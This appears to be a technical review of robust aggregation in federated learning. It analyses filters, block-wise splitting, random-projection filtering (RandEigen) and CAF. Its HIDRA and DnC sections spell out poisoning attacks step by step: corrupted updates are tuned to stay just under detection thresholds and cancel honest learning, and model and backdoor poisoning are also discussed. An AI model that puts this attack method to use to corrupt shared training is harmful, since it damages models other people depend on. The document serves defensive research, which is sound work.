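Choudhary and colleagues argue that the time needed to find the leading direction limits strong aggregators in general, not only filters. They use a reduction, constructing a class of inputs on which any strong aggregator can be used to find the leading direction with little extra computation. If finding that direction is slow on these inputs, every strong aggregator must be slow on them too.

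With the running example's numbers, the construction places 5 per cent of the vectors at distance 100 along a random direction b₁ and another 5 per cent at distance 100 along a perpendicular direction b₂. The remaining vectors are Gaussian and also have length close to 100. The corrupted vectors move the average by 5 along both b₁ and b₂, which is a shift of 7.1 along b₁ + b₂. They also add 500 to the mean squared projection along every direction in the plane of b₁ and b₂. Variance excludes the part due to the shift in the average, which is 7.1² ≈ 50 along b₁ + b₂ and zero along b₁ − b₂. The variance is therefore about 500 along b₁ − b₂, which is the leading direction, about 450 along b₁ + b₂, and about 1 in every direction perpendicular to both.

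The reduction finds this direction in three steps:

1. Run the strong aggregator and subtract its output from the plain average. The aggregator stays close to the honest average, so the difference points roughly along b₁ + b₂.
2. Scale every submitted vector to length 1 and take its inner product with this difference. The result is about 5 for corrupted vectors and seldom more than 0.2 for honest ones, so the εn largest values identify the corrupted vectors.
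3. Pick one corrupted vector and search for another that is perpendicular to it. The difference between the two, each scaled to length 1, gives the leading direction.

Apart from running the aggregator, this takes time of order nd. The argument is sound, and it shows that if the leading direction is hard to find on these particular inputs, then strong aggregation is hard too. Choudhary and colleagues do not prove that it is hard to find on these inputs. They write that they know of no faster method for this class than the general ones, whose running time they give as the smaller of n²d and d³.

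Running power iteration on the example, a check that is not in the paper, suggests that the class is easy. Each step multiplies the component along b₁ − b₂ by 500, the component along b₁ + b₂ by 450 and everything else by about 1, so after two steps the direction lies almost entirely in the plane of b₁ and b₂. The component along b₁ + b₂ shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step relative to the leading one, so about 38 steps bring the direction from 45 degrees away to within 1 degree. In general, the covariance matrix in the paper's proof gives a ratio of the second-largest variance to the largest of about 1 − ε, so the number of steps depends on ε and the desired accuracy but hardly at all on d.

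Choudhary and colleagues give n²d for power iteration because they set a stricter requirement, that the error fall in proportion to 1/n. To meet it, the number of steps may have to grow with n on arbitrary inputs, but on this class it grows only with log n. At ε = 0.1, that is about 22 steps within the plane for 100 vectors and 66 for a million.

The server does not even need all of these steps. After the first two, it can project all the vectors onto the direction it has found. The corrupted vectors usually land far from zero, at up to 100, while the honest ones stay within a few units. The server can then pick two perpendicular corrupted vectors, as in step 3 of the reduction, without running a robust aggregator. If the random start is nearly perpendicular to b₁ or b₂, the server draws another. The total time is of order nd, about what the reduction adds to the aggregator's running time,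 so the reduction does not rule out any aggregator that is more than a constant factor slower than a plain average.

The theorem is also compatible with the algorithm that Dong and colleagues published four years earlier. Combining the two would find the leading direction on this class in nearly linear time, but power iteration does the same more simply.

Choudhary and colleagues state their conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. In their introduction they call the bottleneck fundamental to robust aggregation in general, but then say it "does not appear easy to work around in full generality", and in a later section they call it "somewhat fundamental". In their closing section they restrict the claim to deterministic aggregators that have to work for all feasible distributions, and suggest randomised ones as a way to avoid the bottleneck. Power iteration is randomised, so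 the restricted claim does not cover it. The matrix of inner products is deterministic and exact, and computing it takes the n²d operations that they list themselves. In their largest experiment, n²d is 1.7 × 10¹⁰ and d³ is 4.9 × 10¹⁸.

Finding the exact leading direction takes a lot of computation when n and d are both in the millions and the largest variances are nearly equal, because neither shortcut works. A filter can still use power iteration on such inputs, because it needs only a direction of high variance, not the highest. The filter itself takes longest under an attack that forces many rounds, which also requires many vectors.

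The extra storage is harder to avoid. A plain average needs only a running total, so the server can discard each vector after adding it. A filter has to keep all n vectors, or obtain them again, until it has computed the final weights. For a language model with 10¹⁰ parameters, 100 gradients take 4 terabytes, while the running total takes 40 gigabytes.

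## Splitting vectors into blocks, and the bias this lets in

Block-wise aggregation cuts each submitted vector into short segments, filters each segment separately and joins the results. A filter on 1,000 coordinates needs a covariance matrix with only a million entries, however large the model is. With 100 clients, using the matrix of inner products between the clients' vectors would have made splitting unnecessary. Even so, Lee and colleagues found only two earlier strong aggregators with practical implementations, and both work on blocks.

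### The implementation by Zhu and colleagues

Zhu and colleagues implemented the filter and no-regret reweighting for federated learning. Computing the spectral norm for a whole model took too much computation, so they split each layer of the network into blocks of 1,000 coordinates and ran the aggregator on each block. Their theory section mentions faster algorithms, including those of Cheng and colleagues and of Dong and colleagues, but they did not use these in the experiments.

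They assumed a fixed limit of 10⁻⁵ on the honest variance in every block instead of measuring it. For one attack, which started from an already trained model and used a higher learning rate, they raised the limit to 10⁻⁴. Multiplying the usual limit by √20 gives a threshold of ξ = √20 × 10⁻⁵, or about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. That multiple is just high enough for a corrupted fraction of 0.2, so each block keeps its own guarantee as long as its honest variance is below 10⁻⁵.

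Zhu and colleagues remark that dividing the coordinates into K groups raises the "sample complexity" by a factor of √K, but they leave out the details. Their own error rate suggests that the factor could be K. The attacker's part of the error is of order σ · √(ε/k), where k is the number of training examples behind each client's vector and σ² limits the variance of a single example's gradient. Splitting can multiply this error by √K. Since the error is proportional to 1/√k, each client would need K times as many examples to offset that increase. Adding clients would not help, because their number does not appear in this term. With 60,000 training images shared among 100 clients, each client holds 600, and offsetting the worst case for 320 blocks would take 192,000 images per client.

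The experiments did not reveal this weakness. Zhu and colleagues trained small image classifiers with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They tried six published attacks:

- The Krum attack and the trimmed mean attack are each designed to do as much harm as possible to the aggregator in their name.
- Inner-product manipulation sends vectors that point against the honest average.
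- Model poisoning, model replacement and the distributed backdoor attack try to teach the model wrong answers for chosen inputs. The last of these divides one backdoor trigger among several clients.

The filter and no-regret reweighting performed well against all six attacks, while every other aggregator in the main comparison failed against at least one. Krum lost accuracy under the Krum attack, the trimmed mean failed under the attack designed for it, and the coordinate-wise median failed under model poisoning. On the digits, both block-wise aggregators still worked with 40 malicious clients.

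Lee and colleagues later repeated some of these tests, and their results mostly agreed. Under the trimmed mean attack, a digit classifier reached 14.7 per cent accuracy when trained with plain averaging and 94.1 per cent with the block-wise filter. The exception was model poisoning, which succeeded in 30 per cent of cases against the block-wise filter, 10 per cent against no-regret reweighting and 100 per cent against plain averaging.

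Attacks like these fail because they move the corrupted vectors too far from the honest average within each block. In the running example, splitting the vectors into ten blocks of 1,000 coordinates leaves each corrupted vector 100/√10 ≈ 32 from the honest average in every block. This raises the variance in each block to about 91, far above the threshold of 4.5, so all ten filters remove the corrupted segments. To avoid detection by a block-wise filter, an attack has to stay small in every block.

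### How block size affects running time

Larger blocks leave the attacker fewer places to hide a shift, but they take longer to process. Lee and colleagues measured the time for each training step with an image classifier of roughly 260,000 parameters:

| Coordinates per block | Seconds per step |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35 |
| 2,000 | 77 |
| 3,000 | 112 |
| 4,000 | 172 |
| 5,000 | 263 |

The stated computing time is proportional to n · d · C², where C is the block size. By that formula, blocks of 5,000 should take 25 times as long as blocks of 1,000, but in measurements they took only 7.5 times as long. Having a fifth as many blocks reduces the worst-case bias by a smaller factor, √5 or about 2.2, if the threshold for each block stays the same. Plain averaging took less than a hundredth of a second.

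Lee and colleagues also report six running times, all between 35 and 38 seconds, for block-wise aggregation of BERT, a language model with about 134 million parameters. Three of them match the times for the digit classifier to the hundredth of a second, although BERT has about 500 times as many parameters, so the BERT times are poor evidence of how long the method takes on larger models.

### A small shift in every block

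HIDRA turns the largest shift that a filter tolerates, which is of order √ε · √ξ, into an attack on all the blocks at once. In each block, the attacker

1. computes the average of the honest segments;
2. works out how far from this average the corrupted segments can lie before the variance reaches ξ;
3. places all εn corrupted segments at that distance, in the direction that leads from the honest average towards zero and beyond.

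The attacker then joins the segments into complete vectors and submits them. The variance in each block does not exceed the filter's threshold, so the filter removes nothing and returns the plain average. The attack works equally well on no-regret reweighting, which stops at the same kind of threshold.

Let b be the shift in one block and c the number of blocks. Errors in different blocks affect different coordinates, so their squares add up:

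bias = √(b² + b² + … + b²) = √c · b

If each block has m coordinates, there are c = d/m blocks, and the total bias is of order √(εd/m) · √ξ. The block size m stays fixed because it depends on what the server can compute, so the bias grows like √d, and a model with four times as many parameters has twice the bias. No attack can exceed this bias by more than a constant factor, because the filter guarantees that the bias in each block is at most of order √ε · √ξ.

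For the settings in the HIDRA experiments, the shift in one block is

b = √ε · √((ξ − σ²) / (ε + (1 − ε)²)) = 0.0029

with ε = 0.2, ξ = √20 × 10⁻⁵ and σ² = 10⁻⁵. The classifiers for digits and clothing have about 320,000 parameters, or 320 blocks, so the total bias is √320 · 0.0029 = 0.051. The classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, has about 1.7 million parameters and 1,700 blocks, which gives 0.12. HIDRA's designers plotted their measurements against a simpler prediction that leaves out σ². It gives 0.058 and 0.13, about 14 per cent more.

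These numbers look small, but so are the honest vectors. Under the assumed limit, their standard deviation along any direction within a block is at most √10⁻⁵ = 0.0032. The shift in one block is thus 0.9 of a standard deviation, while the total over 320 blocks is 16 times that standard deviation. The same formula gives the bias for smaller corrupted fractions:

| Corrupted fraction ε | Bias, 320 blocks | Bias, 1,700 blocks |
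|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.024 |
| 0.05 | 0.024 | 0.056 |
| 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.081 |
| 0.2 | 0.051 | 0.12 |

Because the bias grows roughly with √ε, an attacker with a twentieth as many clients still achieves about a fifth of the bias.

### Why pushing against the honest average stops learning

The variance limit restricts how far the attacker can move a block's average, but hardly restricts the direction. HIDRA's designers wanted to ruin the model on all inputs, so they chose the direction that cancels the honest update. If μᵢ is the honest average in block i, the filter's output there is

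μᵢ · (1 − b/‖μᵢ‖)

If the honest average in a block is much longer than b, the parameters in that block still improve, but more slowly. If its length equals b, the output is zero and the parameters stop changing. If it is shorter than b, the output points the opposite way from the honest average, and each step undoes some of what the honest clients have learned. If the digit classifier's honest average has the same length in all 320 blocks, every block is updated in the wrong direction whenever the full average is shorter than 0.051.

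A fixed threshold makes this worse as training goes on. Honest updates usually get shorter as a model approaches a good solution, but the attacker can still add the same amount of bias. Lowering the threshold as the variance of honest updates falls would help, but only to the extent that the variance falls.

### What the attack did in practice

The HIDRA experiments followed the set-up of Zhu and colleagues, with 100 clients, identically distributed data, 20 per cent corruption and blocks of 1,000 coordinates. In each round, every client made five training passes over its own data and sent the change in its parameters. Training lasted 100 rounds on the digit and clothing images and 400 on the photographs.

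HIDRA's designers first measured the bias in round 10 for increasing numbers of coordinates. It grew with √d almost exactly as predicted, on all three datasets and against both the filter and no-regret reweighting. The Krum attack and inner-product manipulation also caused more bias in larger models, because a little bias remained in every block, but they caused much less than HIDRA.

With the filter, accuracy on the digits fell by 87 percentage points, from 94 to 7 per cent, which is slightly worse than random guessing among ten classes. It fell by 70 points on clothing and 62 on photographs. With no-regret reweighting, accuracy fell by the same 87 points on digits and 70 on clothing. HIDRA's designers did not train a full photograph classifier with this second method because one model would have taken several days.

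An attacker who sees only the malicious clients' 20 vectors has to estimate the honest average from them. Under the filter, this weaker attacker still reduced accuracy by 86 points on digits and 65 on clothing, but by only 26 on photographs. An error in the estimate makes part of the shift perpendicular to the honest update, so less of the shift opposes it. Even with partial knowledge, HIDRA did more damage than the earlier attacks did with full knowledge.

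Corrupting fewer clients also worked on some data. With 5 per cent corrupted, accuracy on clothing fell by 74 points, about as much as with 20 per cent. With 10 per cent corrupted, accuracy on photographs fell by just over 20 points. On both digits and photographs, accuracy fell most steeply between 10 and 20 per cent, although the predicted bias rises by less than half over that range. This is probably because the shift became longer than the honest average in many blocks at about that point, which would stop learning instead of just slowing it.

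Lee and colleagues tested the attack again, on digits, clothing and a language task in which BERT classifies the sentiment of short texts as positive or negative. The language test used only 20 clients and 20 training steps. The table gives accuracy in per cent at 20 per cent corruption, next to the filter's accuracy without an attack.

| Task | Filter, no attack | Filter, HIDRA | No-regret, HIDRA | Plain average, HIDRA |
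|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.0 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Clothing | 81.1 | 10.1 | 10.5 | 8.8 |
| Sentiment | 92.9 | 43.7 | 47.1 | 44.8 |

Under this attack, block-wise aggregation protected the model no better than plain averaging. The language result also partly answers an objection reviewers raised to the original experiments, which used only one kind of network.

The reviewers also asked about DnC, an aggregator that avoids large matrices differently, by looking for outliers in a random sample of the coordinates. HIDRA's designers replied with a separate attack, which works because DnC does not recompute the leading direction after removing outliers. The attacker sends one decoy far out along a direction b₁ and places the other corrupted vectors at 2 per cent of that distance along a second direction b₂. The two directions share no nonzero coordinate, so they remain perpendicular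 in any sample of coordinates. In a test on 1,000 coordinates of real gradients from the photographs, DnC removed the decoy and kept all the other corrupted vectors. The bias grew as the attacker moved the vectors farther out, and DnC has no step that limits it.

### How much of the bias comes from splitting

The HIDRA experiments show that a block-wise filter can fail badly, but not how much of the failure comes from splitting, because they did not include an unsplit filter for comparison. Lee and colleagues did not include one in their attack tests either; both older aggregators worked on blocks of 1,000. An unsplit filter would also have allowed some bias, and with only 100 vectors it might have allowed a lot.

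Neither paper calculates the difference, but it follows from the filter's bound. Let Σᵢ be the covariance matrix of the honest vectors in block i, and suppose the server sets each block's threshold at the same multiple of ‖Σᵢ‖. The bias in block i is then at most C · √ε · √‖Σᵢ‖ for some constant C, and adding the squares gives a total of at most C · √ε · √(‖Σ₁‖ + … + ‖Σ_c‖). An unsplit filter with the same multiple has the bound C · √ε · √‖Σ‖. Dividing one by the other gives the factor by which splitting weakens the guarantee:

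splitting penalty = √( (‖Σ₁‖ + … + ‖Σ_c‖) / ‖Σ‖ )

When each block is a single coordinate, the sum is the total variance and the penalty is √(effective rank), the same factor that separates coordinate-wise rules from strong aggregators. The penalty is 1 if one block covers the whole vector. Block-wise filters have penalties between these two values.

The penalty is always between 1 and √c. It is at least 1 because the standard deviation along the leading direction is at most the sum of the blocks' contributions, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives ‖Σ‖ ≤ ‖Σ₁‖ + … + ‖Σ_c‖. It is at most √c because no block varies more along any direction than the whole vector does along its leading direction. If all coordinates are copies of one random number, the penalty is exactly 1, since the blocks all vary together. If the blocks vary independently and equally, and there are far more vectors than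 coordinates, the penalty is close to √c.

The number of vectors also limits the penalty. The spectral norm of a block's covariance is at most the block's total variance, so the sum of these norms over all blocks is at most the total variance of the whole vector. The n vectors vary around their average in at most n − 1 directions, each with variance at most ‖Σ‖, so the total variance is at most (n − 1)‖Σ‖ and the penalty is at most √(n − 1). For 100 vectors this is 9.9, well below √320 ≈ 18 and √1,700 ≈ 41.

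The running example has ten blocks of 1,000 coordinates. With enough vectors, the spectral norm is about 1 for each block and for the whole vector, so the penalty is √10 ≈ 3.2. With only 100 vectors, the norm rises to about (1 + √10)² ≈ 17.3 for each block and 121 for the whole vector, so the penalty falls to √(173/121) ≈ 1.2. The next table gives the largest undetected shift for the same round Gaussian data at larger dimensions, with ε = 0.1 and every threshold at √20 times the honest norm.

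| Coordinates | Ample vectors, unsplit | Ample vectors, blocks | 100 vectors, unsplit | 100 vectors, blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 2.0 | 7.7 | 9.2 |
| 320,000 | 0.63 | 11 | 41 | 52 |
| 1,700,000 | 0.63 | 26 | 93 | 120 |

With ample vectors, the shift grows with the size of the model only if the vectors are split. With 100 vectors, the unsplit filter's shift grows almost as fast as the split filter's, because the measured honest variance grows with d/n. For such data, the penalty approaches 1 + √(n/m) as the model gets larger, which is 1.32 for 100 vectors and blocks of 1,000 coordinates. The growth in proportion to √d that the HIDRA experiments confirmed therefore does not by itself show that an unsplit filter would have done much better.

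HIDRA's theorem gives a worst-case bias of order √(εd) · √‖Σ‖. The last step of its proof assumes that a block's threshold is at least as large as the honest variance of the whole vector. This holds when there are many vectors and they spread equally in every direction. With 100 vectors and thresholds that follow the honest variance, a large model's whole-vector variance far exceeds the threshold of any block, and the √(n − 1) limit applies instead.

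Other data can come close to that limit. Suppose the honest vectors vary along only one direction in each of 1,700 blocks, independently and with equal variance. With 100 vectors, the whole-vector norm is about 26 times that of a block, and the penalty is √(1,700/26) ≈ 8. Real gradients could be closer to either case. For example, clients with unusual data may deviate in many blocks at once. This raises ‖Σ‖ and lowers the penalty, but only because it weakens the unsplit filter.

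The fixed threshold in the experiments adds further bias, to which the √(n − 1) limit does not apply. If the honest variance in most blocks were 10⁻⁷ instead of 10⁻⁵, a threshold that scaled with it would reduce the shift in those blocks to a tenth. The HIDRA paper correctly notes that an attacker can adapt to separate thresholds for each block, but the attacker would then be limited to the smaller shift. The paper does not test separate thresholds.

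In the digit experiment, whether an unsplit filter would detect HIDRA's attack depends on the missing measurement. The corrupted vectors lie 0.014 from the honest average in each block, or 0.26 over all 320 blocks. They add about 0.011 to the variance along the combined direction of the shift, which is about 240 times the threshold for one block. If the honest variance of the whole vector were still 10⁻⁵, an unsplit filter would detect the attack at once. But if the honest vectors varied together across all the blocks, their variance could be as high as 320 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.0032. The unsplit threshold would then be 0.014, and the filter would miss the attack.

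A server can measure the penalty directly if it has a clean batch of vectors as large as the batches it filters. It computes the n × n matrix of inner products for each block, then adds these matrices to get the matrix for the full vectors. The formula uses only the largest eigenvalue of each block's matrix and of the sum. With 100 vectors, this takes seconds, even for 1.7 million coordinates.

Splitting can also help when some parts of a model vary much less than others. Suppose there are two blocks with ample vectors, and the honest variance in every direction is 100 in one block and 1 in the other. An unsplit filter has to set its threshold for the high-variance block, at √20 · 100 ≈ 447. At ε = 0.1, an attacker can then shift the low-variance block by 7.0, or seven of its standard deviations. Separate filters would limit the shift in that block to 0.63 and the total shift over both blocks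 to 6.3.

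## Filtering in a random projection

RandEigen, the filter that Lee and colleagues published in 2025, handles long vectors without cutting them into blocks. It compresses each vector into about a thousand random combinations of its coordinates, looks for outliers among the compressed vectors, and averages the original vectors that remain. It doesn't need an estimate of the honest vectors' variance, because it stops filtering when the largest variance in any direction settles rather than when that variance falls below a threshold.

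### The procedure

1. Draw a random matrix A with d rows and k = ln(d)/0.01 columns. Every entry is an independent Gaussian number with mean 0 and variance 1/k.
2. Multiply each submitted vector x by A, which gives a projected vector y with k coordinates.
3. Find the leading direction of the projected vectors, and the variance along it, by power iteration.
4. Stop if this variance differs from the previous round's by at most one part in 100,000, if no more than (1 − 5ε)n vectors remain, or after 2εn rounds.
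5. Otherwise measure how far each y lies from the average along the leading direction. Delete each vector with a probability equal to its distance divided by the largest distance, and go back to step 3.

The output is the plain average of the original vectors whose projections the filter kept. In the running example, with 10,000 coordinates, k is 921. For the image classifier that Lee and colleagues trained, with 2¹⁸ parameters, k is about 1,250, and for BERT, with 2²⁷, it is about 1,870. Power iteration then runs for about 40 steps on a k × k matrix, which takes little compute.

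Step 5 scores vectors by their distance, whereas the filter described earlier used the squared distance. This makes it discard many more honest vectors. In the running example, the average lies at 10 along v, with the corrupted vectors 90 beyond it and the honest ones about 10 behind it. The first round removes every corrupted vector, and each honest vector with probability 10/90, or about 11 per cent. Since nine tenths of the vectors are honest, the filter loses about as many honest vectors as corrupted ones. With squared distances, it would lose only 1.2 per cent of the honest vectors.

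Signed distances from the mean always add up to zero, so if the corrupted vectors lie on one side and the honest ones on the other, both groups have the same total distance and lose the same number of members on average. Lee and colleagues base their proof on this equality, which is enough for correctness because the corrupted group is much smaller and runs out first.

### Why a projection preserves lengths

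Each coordinate of y is a sum of the coordinates of x, each multiplied by an independent Gaussian number of variance 1/k, so it is Gaussian with variance ‖x‖²/k. The squared length of y is the sum of k such squares, so its mean is ‖x‖² and its relative standard deviation is √(2/k). With k = 921, a vector of length 100 has a projected length of about 100, with a standard deviation of about 2.3.

This calculation does not depend on x's original number of coordinates. Multiplication by A is linear, so the projection also approximately preserves the distances between vectors in the set. The chance of a large error falls exponentially as k grows, so a k proportional to log n is enough for all pairs of n vectors at once. This is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. Lee and colleagues use log d in place of log n, which is more than enough when there are fewer vectors than coordinates.

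The attacker must not know A in advance. A matrix that reduces 10,000 coordinates to 921 sends a 9,079-dimensional space of vectors to zero. An attacker who knew A could place the corrupted vectors a million units out in that space, and the filter would have no basis for deleting them because their projections would be exactly zero. RandEigen therefore draws a fresh, secret matrix each time it runs. *Screen Before You Fetch* (2025), which uses compressed vectors to screen models in networks without a central server, faces the same problem, so its protocol requires every client to commit to its model before the random seed for that round exists.

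### What compression does to the variance

A random projection can preserve lengths and still change the variance along each direction, which a filter depends on. In the running example, the honest vectors have length 100 both before and after projection. Before projection, their total variance of 10,000 is spread over 10,000 directions, with 1 in each. Afterward, the same total is spread over 921 directions, so each has about 11, and the leading one about 18. The distance between the honest and corrupted vectors does not change, so corrupted vectors at distance 100 still stand out clearly, but the larger honest variance along each direction makes smaller shifts harder to detect.

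The effect is much larger for long vectors. For round honest data with 1.7 million coordinates and far more vectors than that, k is 1,435, and the honest standard deviation rises from 1 to about 34 in every projected direction. Suppose a tenth of the vectors are corrupted and placed at distance 34 along a secret direction. A filter on the full vectors would find them 34 standard deviations out, but in the projection they are only one standard deviation out. RandEigen therefore deletes them at about the same rate as honest vectors, and the average stays off by about 3.4. This bias grows without limit as d increases, because d/k does.

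In general, a standard bound for Gaussian matrices puts the honest standard deviation along the leading projected direction at no more than about

√‖Σ‖ · (1 + √(effective rank / k))

The factor in brackets plays the same role as the splitting penalty from the previous section. The table compares the two for round Gaussian data, with blocks of 1,000 coordinates.

| Coordinates | Ample vectors, projection | Ample vectors, blocks | 100 vectors, projection | 100 vectors, blocks |
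|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 320,000 | 17 | 18 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1,700,000 | 35 | 41 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

For data of this shape, projecting to k coordinates weakens a filter about as much as cutting the vectors into blocks of 1,000. The projection is better when the effective rank is below k but the variance is scattered over many blocks. In the earlier example of such data, the honest vectors vary along one direction in each of 1,700 blocks. With many vectors, cutting into blocks weakens the filter by a factor of 41, and projecting weakens it by a factor of 2.1. With 100 vectors, the factors are about 8 for blocks and 1.2 for the projection. The effective rank of 100 vectors is at most 99, so the projection does little harm on a federated server of ordinary size.

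*Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* (2026) proposes running existing robust rules on randomly projected gradients, but points out that projection mixes coordinates and so destroys the evidence that coordinate-wise methods rely on. A coordinate-wise median easily resists a corrupted vector with one extreme entry, but projection spreads that entry thinly over all k coordinates.

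### Stopping without a threshold

Lee and colleagues' main rule is to stop when the leading variance no longer changes. They argue that each round of deletions should lower this variance as long as the corrupted vectors shift the average by a large amount, so once it stops changing, the remaining shift must be small. The size limit covers the case in which the variance never settles. There are at most εn corrupted vectors and, in the proof, at most εn honest vectors that lie unusually far out, for a total of at most 2εn outliers. The number of non-outliers the filter deletes is very unlikely to exceed the number of outliers it deletes by more than εn. So once it has deleted 5εn vectors, it has almost certainly deleted all the outliers.

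Both stopping rules cause problems at the settings used in the experiments. With 100 vectors, deleting one typically changes the leading variance by a per cent or more, a thousand times the tolerance, so the variance would settle only by coincidence. For round data with fewer vectors than coordinates, the leading variance rises as vectors are deleted. In the running example's 10,000 dimensions, it is 121 for 100 honest vectors and about 229 for 50. The size limit depends on ε. At ε = 0.1 it stops the filter once half the vectors are gone, but at ε = 0.2, where Lee and colleagues ran most of their comparisons, (1 − 5ε)n is zero and the limit never applies. The remaining limit is the cap of 2εn rounds, or 40 rounds for 100 vectors. For Gaussian data, one round deletes almost a third of the honest vectors, so 40 rounds would leave nothing to average. RandEigen trained accurate models at ε =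 0.2, so the code behind those results probably stops sooner than the published pseudocode would.

*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) describes a simpler filter that also needs no threshold, called CAF (covariance bound-agnostic filter). It needs only an upper limit f on the number of corrupted vectors. CAF lowers weights according to squared distance along the leading direction, as in the filter described earlier, until the total weight falls below n − 2f. It then returns the average from the round with the smallest leading variance.

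This works because, by the earlier analysis of the filter, the corrupted vectors lose more weight than the honest ones whenever the leading variance is above a certain multiple of ‖Σ‖. If the variance had stayed above that level in every round, the corrupted vectors would have lost more than f of the 2f units of weight removed, but they only had f to lose. So the variance was below that level in at least one round. The server doesn't need to know the level, since the smallest variance over all rounds must also be below it.

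### What the theorems guarantee

Lee and colleagues first analyse RandEigen without the projection. For ε up to 1/12, their theorem states that the expected bias is at most

√20 · (2/ε + 2) · √‖Σ‖

The factor does not contain d, but it grows as the corrupted fraction shrinks, whereas the best possible bound falls in proportion to √ε. The term 2/ε comes from the proof's definition of an outlier. The proof assumes that discarding up to a fraction 5ε of the honest vectors moves their average by at most δ = √20 · √‖Σ‖. A group of εn honest vectors could still lie as far as δ/ε from the average, so the proof counts a vector as an outlier only if it is more than about 2δ/ε away. The proof shows that deletions fall disproportionately on outliers while the shift exceeds this distance, but it does not cover smaller shifts.

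Part of the excess arises because δ is larger than necessary. Discarding a share 5ε of any set moves its average by at most √(5ε/(1 − 5ε)) standard deviations. With this value in place of √20, the factor would be smaller, 22 at ε = 1/12 and 46 at ε = 0.01, but it would still increase as ε decreases.

The corresponding bound of Allouah and colleagues for CAF, with f = εn, is

bias² ≤ 6ε(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε)² · ‖Σ‖

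The bound holds for every input, without averaging over random choices, and for any corrupted fraction below one half. The table gives each bound as a multiple of √‖Σ‖, next to the error of √ε/2 that no aggregator can avoid when only the variance is known.

| Corrupted fraction ε | Unavoidable | CAF | RandEigen, unprojected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 903 |
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 188 |
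| 1/12 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 116 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 1.6 | no bound |

Ignoring its constant, the coordinate-wise median's √(εd) stays below 116 at ε = 1/12 until the vectors have about 160,000 coordinates, and below 903 at ε = 0.01 until they have about 82 million. Lee and colleagues call their bound near-optimal, but this is true only in that the bound does not depend on d for a fixed ε. The experiments give no evidence that RandEigen actually gets worse as corruption falls. A server could also run it with ε = 1/12 regardless of the expected corruption, because the bound for 1/12 covers all smaller fractions, but the size limit would then let the filter discard up to 42 per cent of the vectors.

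The step from the unprojected filter to RandEigen itself is weaker. Lee and colleagues claim the same bias for both, in expectation, meaning on average over the random matrix and the random deletions. A bound on the average allows occasional runs with a much larger bias. They support the claim with three results:

- One theorem describes the "expected" leading direction of the projected vectors, which is the true leading direction multiplied by A. Since the entries of A average zero, so does this expected direction, and the equation that should identify it as an eigenvector reads 0 = 0.
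- Another says that a vector's distance along the leading direction survives projection. Its proof projects only the part of the vector that lies along that direction. The algorithm projects the whole vector, and the remaining part can be far longer. This remainder is what raises the honest standard deviation from 1 to 34 in the example above.
- A corollary says that the deletion probability of any one vector changes by more than 1/9 with a chance of at most 8/d^0.225. For 2¹⁸ coordinates this is 0.48, and for the 10,000 of the running example it is slightly above 1, so it says nothing. Adding up the chances for 100 vectors gives a useful limit only beyond about 8 trillion coordinates.

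The 8/d^0.225 bound is loose, since for Gaussian matrices the true chance of an error of that size in one inner product is about one per cent or less at 2¹⁸ coordinates. The omission in the second theorem is more serious, because the example of round data with ample vectors shows that the projected filter's bias does grow with d. The printed factor is so large that the example would exceed it only with more than roughly four billion coordinates and even more vectors. Still, no bound for this version can be free of d and hold for all honest data. A correct bound would have to include the effective rank divided by k.

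### Running time, and the claim to be first

Computing the projection takes n · d · k multiplications, so for a fixed number of vectors the running time grows like d · log d. Lee and colleagues measured this growth on gradients of the image classifier, where RandEigen ran about 15 times as fast as the older filter on 1,000 coordinates and over 300 times as fast on about 9,000. The older filter computed a full covariance matrix and its exact eigenvectors, so the speedup grows roughly with the square of the number of coordinates. These speedups do not carry over to comparisons with the shortcuts for finding the leading direction.

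For 100 vectors, RandEigen uses a projection with over a thousand coordinates to approximate the distances between them, although 99 well-chosen coordinates would give all the distances exactly. If the vectors have 1.7 million coordinates each, the projection takes 2.4 × 10¹¹ multiplications, 14 times as many as the exact matrix of inner products.

Projecting the vectors takes fewer multiplications than computing their pairwise inner products when the number of vectors, n, exceeds the projected dimension, k. With 10,000 vectors, it takes about a seventh as many. The main alternative is then power iteration on the full vectors, which has to be rerun in every round, whereas the projection is done only once. If power iteration takes about 50 steps per round, projecting requires less computation when the filter needs more than about 14 rounds.

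The random matrix can also take a lot of memory. For BERT it has 2.5 × 10¹¹ entries, or a terabyte at four bytes each, so a server has to generate it in pieces. Lee and colleagues report using at most 0.05 gigabytes of extra graphics memory, although the full matrix for their small image classifier would fill 1.3 gigabytes. Sparse random matrices, in which most entries are zero, require less arithmetic than Gaussian ones, and *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* recommends them as an alternative.

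The algorithms of Cheng and colleagues and of Dong and colleagues ran in nearly linear time before RandEigen, which has been claimed to be the first strong aggregator to do so. Their proofs cover the fast versions directly, but the algorithms required the honest variance as an input and had no practical code for neural-network gradients. CAF, which appeared earlier in 2025, has both a threshold-free rule and a power-iteration version that its designers used in training. Its running time is of order f · n · d · log d, so it is not nearly linear if the number of corrupted vectors, f, grows with n. RandEigen may still be the first implemented filter to combine a single pass over the full vectors with no preset threshold, but the proof of its bias bound is incomplete.

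### Results in training

Lee and colleagues ran RandEigen on the three tasks on which HIDRA had defeated the block-wise filters: digits, clothing and the language task with BERT. The image tasks used 100 clients, 20 of them corrupted, and 100 training steps. With no attack, RandEigen matched plain averaging on both image tasks and was 2.0 points less accurate on the language task. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

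| Task | RandEigen, no attack | RandEigen, HIDRA | Block-wise filter, HIDRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 94.5 | 93.4 | 9.8 |
| Clothing | 81.1 | 76.8 | 10.1 |
| Sentiment | 92.5 | 92.7 | 43.7 |

HIDRA relies on blocks with known thresholds. RandEigen has neither blocks nor known thresholds, and Lee and colleagues attribute its success to both differences. They did not test the two separately, for example by running RandEigen on blocks or a filter with a threshold on whole vectors, so their results do not show how much the projection contributed. They acknowledge that the version of HIDRA they ran "overfits to sharp thresholds".

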